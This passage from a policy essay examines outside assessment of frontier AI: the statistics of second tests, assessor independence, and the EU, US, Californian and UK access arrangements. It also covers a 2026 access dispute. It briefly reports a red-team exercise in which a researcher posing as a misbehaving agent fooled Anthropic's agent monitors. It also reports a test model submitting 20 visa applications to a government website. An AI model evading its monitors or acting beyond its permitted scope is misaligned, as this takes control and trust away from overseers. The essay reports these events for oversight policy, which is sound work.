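**Step 5: data from after the release updates the estimates.** Suppose police seize a gang's records, and the institute narrows its range to between 90 and 120 groups. The estimated loss is now under the limit, at between about $34m and $45m. New data could equally have pushed the estimate over the limit, and the developer would then have to tighten its safeguards. Anthropic does part of this step. After it disclosed the missing filters, it retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to a cybersecurity blog's reading of the company's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That correction came from the company's own records,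 and nobody regularly gives developers new figures on attackers.

### What a second test adds

The external assessor's tests in step 3 are useful only if they can find something the developer missed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is over a capability threshold, and that the developer's test misses 30% of models over the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of those under it.

Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be over the threshold and 800 under it. The test would wrongly clear 60 of the 200 and rightly clear 720 of the 800. Of the 780 cleared models, 60 would be over the threshold, so one negative result lowers the chance that a model is over the threshold from 20% to 7.7%.

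An assessor then tests the 780 cleared models again, using a test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, the second test clears 18 of the 60 models over the threshold and 648 of the 720 under it. The chance that a model cleared twice is over the threshold is then 18 in 666, or 2.7%. If the second test makes the same errors on the same models, it clears all 780 again and the chance stays at 7.7%, although a board would see two reassuring reports in both cases.

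This kind of independence differs from having no financial interest in the result. A university laboratory with no ties to the developer will repeat the developer's errors if it uses the same questions and software. A rival company has a conflict of interest, but its engineers may write different tests and find problems the developer missed. It therefore matters what a second assessor did differently, as well as who paid for the work. Using other tasks, or a helpful-only version of the model, would make shared errors less likely, though this may not help much if the model can distinguish every test from ordinary use.

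The result also depends on the starting estimate of 20%, which is a judgement. Someone who started at 50% would still put the chance at 10% after two unrelated negative results. Two careful assessors with different starting estimates could therefore agree about every test but disagree about whether to release the model.

### When the assessors disagree

Sometimes the developer's test clears a model and the assessor's test raises an alarm. In the example, this happens to 114 of the 1,000 models, and 42 of them are over the threshold. The alarm is more likely to be false than true, but the chance that the model is over the threshold is 37%, nearly twice the chance before either test.

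The table compares several rules for the same 1,000 models, assuming that the two tests' errors are unrelated:

| Rule | Over the threshold but cleared (of 200) | Under it but treated as over (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer decides, and goes by its own test | 60 | 80 |
| The developer decides, and acts only if both tests raise an alarm | 102 | 8 |
| The more cautious finding prevails | 18 | 152 |
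| A public authority settles disagreements and is right 80% of the time | About 35 | About 37 |

At present the developer usually decides. OpenAI's framework makes the company's leadership responsible for all final decisions, including accepting any remaining risk, though the board can reverse them. The developer knows the model best, can act quickly and is accountable for the result. An assessor may be wrong, and loses little if a useful model comes out late. But a developer that wants to launch can dismiss an outside alarm as probably false. In the example, it would be right about 63% of such alarms, but would still release 42 dangerous models that the assessor had caught. If it also used the assessor's negative results to dismiss its own alarms, it would clear more than half of all the dangerous models.

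METR's disagreement with Anthropic is one example. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests were no longer very informative. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the model couldn't automate Anthropic's research. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%.

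Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. After asking them about it, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a key field.

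Anthropic's conclusion therefore stood, and METR expected the company to correct its account of the survey. A rule for disagreements has to cover cases like this, where the assessor accepts the developer's conclusion but not the argument for it. Delaying a release for that reason would often be excessive. Publishing a reply would take the developer little effort, and requiring one would make it harder to reuse the same weak argument for the next model.

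Letting the more cautious finding prevail would protect the public better, cutting the number of dangerous models cleared from 60 to 18. Developers already do something similar when they add safeguards because they "cannot rule out" a capability. But this rule nearly doubles the false alarms, and each additional assessor adds more. With five assessors whose errors are unrelated, 41% of the models under the threshold would set off at least one alarm. Developers would then have a reason to invite fewer assessors, or more lenient ones.

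A public authority has no product to sell and a better claim to decide for everyone else. It also makes the fewest errors overall in the table, but only on the assumption that it is right 80% of the time. If it were right only half the time, it would clear 60 dangerous models and wrongly hold back 80 others, the same errors as relying on the developer's test. It would also have to settle disagreements about 228 of the 1,000 models, which is a lot for an office with few specialists. Neither the British nor the American institute can currently overrule a developer.

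For the most severe risks, combining these rules looks best. If any qualified assessor raised an alarm, the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards or briefly delay the release, and a public authority would then make the final decision by a fixed date. A delay of a few weeks is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release, especially if the developer is about to publish the model's weights, which it can't take back. For less serious risks, the developer could decide and publish its reasons together with the assessor's objections.

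### How developers can weaken an outside assessor

All these rules depend on the assessor being able to report bad news. Developers usually arrange the assessments, so they can make that reporting harder without telling anyone to lie.

An assessor that depends on a developer's fees may lose the next contract if it is too critical. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25m in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27m for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, after hiding large debts. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made the board's audit committee, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditor.

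Anthropic's policy similarly bars a reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in the company. Individual reviewers and their superiors can't have one either, and they can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The policy also advises against reviewers whose success depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. This is a weak test, because an assessor that got 90% of its income from AI companies would pass it. Public funding would remove that dependence, though the assessor might then hesitate to criticise the government.

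A developer can also choose a lenient assessor, or hire several and publish only the most favorable result. Suppose a developer secretly commissions three reviews, each with the error rates from the earlier example, and publishes one that clears the model. Of the 200 dangerous models, 131 will each get at least one clearance, as will 799 of the 800 others. Readers who think the published review was the only one would put the chance that the model is over the threshold at 7.7%, when it is actually 14%. One remedy is to announce each review when it begins, so that outsiders notice if its results never appear.

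Another remedy is to have someone other than the managers choose the reviewers. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and it can also demand a review itself. The Trust had not done so by the time of the August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web. Without such a demand, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model over the company's threshold for automated AI research and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk.

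Limited access can weaken an assessment even when the company neither pays nor chooses the assessor. In 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR reports that the researcher, acting as a misbehaving agent, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks this would be very hard for current models because their planning would also be visible to the monitors. An assessor with access only to the public product could not have learned either of these things.

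Companies have good reasons to keep some information from the public, but an assessor can judge whether they withhold too much. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to METR and an internal stress-testing team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. It also gave METR an unredacted version of its Opus 4.6 sabotage risk report, according to METR (2026). Under the July policy, the company can withhold text from its external reviewers only for legal reasons. At least 200 employees also receive the final unredacted report and can object if the public version is misleading.

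A developer may control what the assessor publishes. When METR reviewed the argument about automated research, a nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive information or veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing and let the critical review appear. It had let METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way, so people would have noticed a veto. Even so, an assessor that knows the developer has a veto may soften its criticism in advance. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement reveals no company secrets and helps readers judge how far they can rely on the public version.

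Some of these weaknesses would be easier to fix if the law required outside assessment and set its terms. But an assessment also has to arrive in time to inform the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before it goes to outside reviewers, who receive it at about the same time as the board and the Trust. The policy asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. The company wants to move towards having outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this. METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 argument in May 2026, two months after starting work on the review. Anthropic had by then announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

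## The laws and agreements that give institutes access and information

METR could review Anthropic's reasoning only because Anthropic agreed to show it. Most government testing also depends on the developer's consent. A few laws require developers to share something, but mostly documents and incident reports, not early access to models. The table compares the main arrangements as of December 2026:

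| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What developers share | What government gives back | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed, by promise only | A public safety framework, with further details for their home governments | Nothing specified | No penalty |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers offering the most capable models in the EU | Risk reports, incident reports and, on demand, access to the model | Guidance on how to comply | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
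| US Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; developers only if they choose | Up to 30 days' early access | Test results "as appropriate", and help with choosing early users | No penalty in the order |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power | Public risk reports, and confidential incident reports | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | A fine of up to $1m per violation |
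| UK agreements | Nobody, legally | Early access to models, and details of safeguards | Test results, and help with fixing weaknesses | No penalty |

Nearly all of this information goes from developers to governments. None of the five arrangements requires a government to tell developers how many criminal gangs there are or how well hospitals are defended.

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish their safety frameworks. If details were too sensitive to publish, the companies would share them, where appropriate, with trusted bodies, including their home governments. When assessing risks, they were to consider results from outside evaluators, their home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate".

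The home government of OpenAI and Anthropic is the US government, so the wording gives the British institute no claim of its own on their models and arguably lets Washington decide which foreign testers are appropriate. This hardly mattered in 2024, when the British and American institutes were testing models together, but it became important in 2026.

The promise had some effect, since thirteen organisations had published frameworks by October 2025. But the commitments contain no penalty for companies that missed the February 2025 deadline or published frameworks with very little content.

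### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can demand documents from them. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code.

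The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company with a turnover of $50bn up to $1.5bn for refusing access, and it can require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market.

The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way for developers to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

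The code's chapter on safety and security requires developers to gather model-independent information about each systemic risk, such as literature reviews, market analyses of what other models can do, records of past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts. In the invented ransomware case, the company would have to look for evidence about the number of gangs. But the duty falls only on the company, so a developer could comply by reading the NCSC's forecasts and interviewing a few former police officers, without learning anything from police files. The code would work better if an authority also had to answer developers' questions, even if only with a range.

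The code also requires developers to have independent external evaluators test a model before release, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call, and found none. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations can do this work. After release, developers must give some outside evaluators free access, including to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish what they find.

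European officials still get little time with a model before its launch. The AI Office normally receives the developer's report by the time the model goes on the market, and sometimes a little later. Developers can remove text from the report only if a national security law requires it. That exception may matter for American companies, whose government now tests their models in secret.

The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. These reports could eventually become a good source of evidence about real attacks, but the definition of a reportable incident may not cover all of them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents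 may not be.

### Executive Order 14409 and the other American arrangements

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers only the cyber abilities of AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring these abilities. The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". NIST, the parent body of the American institute, has only a consulting role.

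Developers can ask the government whether a model in development is likely to qualify. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners would use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure. For example, a water company could search its own systems for flaws before criminals had a model that could find them.

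The order also created a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators work together to find and confirm software flaws and distribute repairs. Of the five arrangements, it comes closest to a regular exchange of information about targets. Developers could learn from it which flaws defenders are slow to fix, though the order doesn't require anyone to share repair rates.

Developers may learn less about the tests of their own models. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, expects the process to work like a classified intelligence function and notes that the government will share results with developers only "as appropriate". A company could therefore learn that its model is over the threshold but not which ability put it there, making it harder to design a suitable safeguard.

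The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models have gone through it.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if large developers decline to take part, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, an expert at the think tank called the order a good start but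 wanted more robust policy.

However, "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. The Congressional Research Service also says that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A developer could decline a review without violating the order, but it would know that the government had intervened in other ways.

According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message as telling companies to police themselves.

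On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force declared that companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) traces this to Anthropic's disclosure of incidents that involved government systems. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, but nobody processed them. The task force called reporting a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

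The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling the government's approach. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that one of the task force's leaders is building a system through which companies would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

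Congress could make testing compulsory. In July, the Congressional Research Service pointed to the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and to the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, then a discussion draft, which covers transparency and security testing. A statute would last longer than an executive order, which the next president can revoke, as President Trump did with President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

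### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500m have the strictest duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none can comply by saying so.

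Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries are useful because a model can cause harm inside a company before any customer has access to it.

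The law does not give the state or any institute access to a model. Its definition of an incident is fairly narrow, mostly covering deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. The 20 visa applications probably wouldn't have counted as an incident, although they showed something important about how the model behaved. The office's yearly summaries, due to start in 2027, will therefore give risk modellers more information about severe incidents than about near misses.

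### The UK's voluntary agreements

The UK has no equivalent law. The AI Security Institute gets models because companies agree to share them, in some cases under a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum that the British government signed with OpenAI in July 2025 is not legally binding. The institute also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

Companies have good reasons to take part. The institute's specialists attack their safeguards for free, sometimes using classified knowledge that the companies could not buy. A good relationship with the British government may also be valuable. But if a company stops sharing, the institute can do little except say publicly that it didn't test the model.

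### The access dispute of September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a restricted model, without first giving it to the British institute, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model to a group of American organisations and working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones.

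On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

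The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. A senior official also told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The British institute had tested many of these models before release, which seems inconsistent with that policy, though the policy may have been recent or loosely applied.

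It is less clear what the companies did. Politico reported that Anthropic, which declined to comment, appeared to have gone along with the request so far, and Mythos 5.1 fits that account. Kelly counted the new launches as the second time in a month that Anthropic had held back a model, but his article relied on Politico's report of the request. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and it is unknown whether it withheld anything.

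On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again share models with the British institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters story, presents this as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic, which had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September. The institute has since tested at least one new American model before its launch, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

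Delaying an institute's access to a model can matter as much as refusing it. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before launch, and the British institute must wait for a 30-day American review to end. The British institute would have ten days, enough for its quick tests but not for a full investigation. If the developer finished the model only 30 days before launch, the British institute would have no time to test it. Testing in both countries at once would avoid this.

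The American concern is still reasonable. Sharing a model with another tester raises the risk of theft or an accident like the one in July, and officials who expect a model to find security flaws in government networks would want to repair them first. But this is a better argument for strict security at the British institute than for delaying its access, because the institute is one of the few bodies that might find weaknesses in the model's safeguards before criminals do.

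### Voluntary access or legal powers

A UK law forcing companies to hand over their models would probably have done little about Mythos 5.1. Such a law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The EU's powers have a similar limit, because they depend on a developer placing its model on the EU market.

A UK law requiring access for testing would have applied to Claude Opus 5.5 if Anthropic wanted British customers to use it. Anthropic would have had to choose between a request from its own government and a legal duty abroad. It might have persuaded the White House to allow the tests, or launched the model later in the UK, leaving British companies to wait for a tool their American competitors already had. The law would have strengthened the UK's bargaining position, but it couldn't have guaranteed access.

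A legal requirement to give access is easier to justify when a developer is unwilling to do so voluntarily. Voluntary access works best with companies that are fairly confident in their safeguards, or at least want others to think they are. If one developer refuses, its weak safeguards may be the source of most of the misuse risk. A law could require that developer to give access, at least if it sells in the country, and would keep the other developers from losing time to a competitor that skips the tests.

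However, companies now give the British institute things that would be hard to specify in a statute, such as models with their cyber filters switched off and their engineers' explanations of how the safeguards work. If sharing became a legal duty, a company's lawyers might release only what the law lists, and the institute could understand each model less well despite receiving more of them.

Aviation has a way to reduce this problem for incident reports. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of unsafe events from American pilots and others. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. NASA has no power to punish pilots, so they can be open with it. The American task force may be taking a similar approach. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company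 Emergent, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit the liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. This could encourage reports, but a company shouldn't escape responsibility for serious negligence just because it reported the result.

Laws are also slow to take effect. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until two years later. Over roughly the same period, AI models went from failing most apprentice-level hacking tasks to breaking into Zero Energy, the British institute's hardest practice network. A law that listed particular tests would have been out of date before it applied. A better law would establish a right of access and let the testers choose the tests, which is largely how the EU's evaluation powers work.

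There is little evidence about which approach produces better assessments. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and the voluntary system has produced good tests but has also shown how easily it can stop. Combining legal requirements with voluntary agreements seems best. A law could guarantee a minimum, such as two weeks' access to any model above a set level of ability before its release in the country, and a regulator could deal with refusals. The institute could continue to negotiate for anything beyond that, and companies would have less reason to fear it if it couldn't fine them. However, companies might treat the legal minimum as all they had to provide.

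### The British debate

The dispute gave the British debate about regulation a concrete example. On the day the Telegraph reported the White House's reversal, Butcher (2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*) cited press reports that the British government was preparing to push for tougher AI security measures and for international regulation. Later that month, Taylor asked in The House, a magazine about Parliament, whether the institute was still fit for purpose. She credited the institute with keeping the UK in touch with American and Chinese developments.

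The institute has said that it does not seek to impose requirements. This fits its role as a tester and probably helps it keep companies' trust, but it leaves open whether another body, such as Parliament or a regulator, should impose them.

In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out that only legislation could give the institute the power to compel access, but they focused on making it less dependent on early access. They want it to support a British industry of companies that test and check AI systems, partly through Inspect, its free testing software, which several other institutes already use. The institute could help define what these companies must be able to do before they assess AI for power stations or hospitals, and the UK's national accreditation body could certify those that qualify.

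They also recommend more research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. The institute could then act as a neutral mediator, since it belongs to neither the United States nor China. They accept that some of this would require a wider mandate and warn against overstretching the technical staff.

These are sensible ways to make the institute useful even if it loses access again, but they wouldn't replace early testing. A private British tester would also need a developer's permission, and would have less influence than the institute over a reluctant developer. Research on verification could help more in the long run, if it let outsiders confirm a developer's claims without having the model themselves.

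### Countries without a leading developer

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten other countries have set up bodies similar to the British institute. Most of these countries have no company at the frontier of AI development, and a small country has little influence over foreign ones. If such a country required early access by law, a developer might decide that its market was too small to justify complying. The EU avoids this problem because its 27 members act together and few developers would want to lose all their customers there.

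An incident can affect these countries even if nobody there built or bought the model. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The EU, California and the American task force have their own reporting rules, but none requires a company to tell an affected government elsewhere. An agreement between institutes to pass on such reports within a few days would take little effort and might prevent a second breach.

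An institute without early access can still do useful tests. It can download open-weight models on the day they are released, and these now match the cyber abilities of leading closed models within months. It can also test models in languages that American and British testers neglect. In 2025, the international network of institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. An attacker could exploit this wherever the model was available.

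Such institutes may contribute most by describing the risk landscape. Suppose a new model can exploit a flaw in a hospital records program that 5% of British hospitals use. A developer that looked only at British data might consider the flaw minor. But if 60% of a smaller country's 200 hospitals use the program, 120 hospitals there are exposed. That country's institute could learn this from its health ministry without seeing the model. It could also report how long those hospitals usually take to install software fixes and which gangs have attacked them before.

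Pooling this information would make it more useful. If a gang attacks 20 hospitals a year across ten countries, each country may see only two cases and take them for unrelated crimes. Together, the institutes could recognise the pattern, estimate how often the gang succeeds and give developers a better figure for their risk models. Smaller countries would also have something to offer in return for test results. Because a list of exposed hospitals would be useful to attackers, an institute could share the percentage of hospitals exposed and the average repair time but withhold the names.
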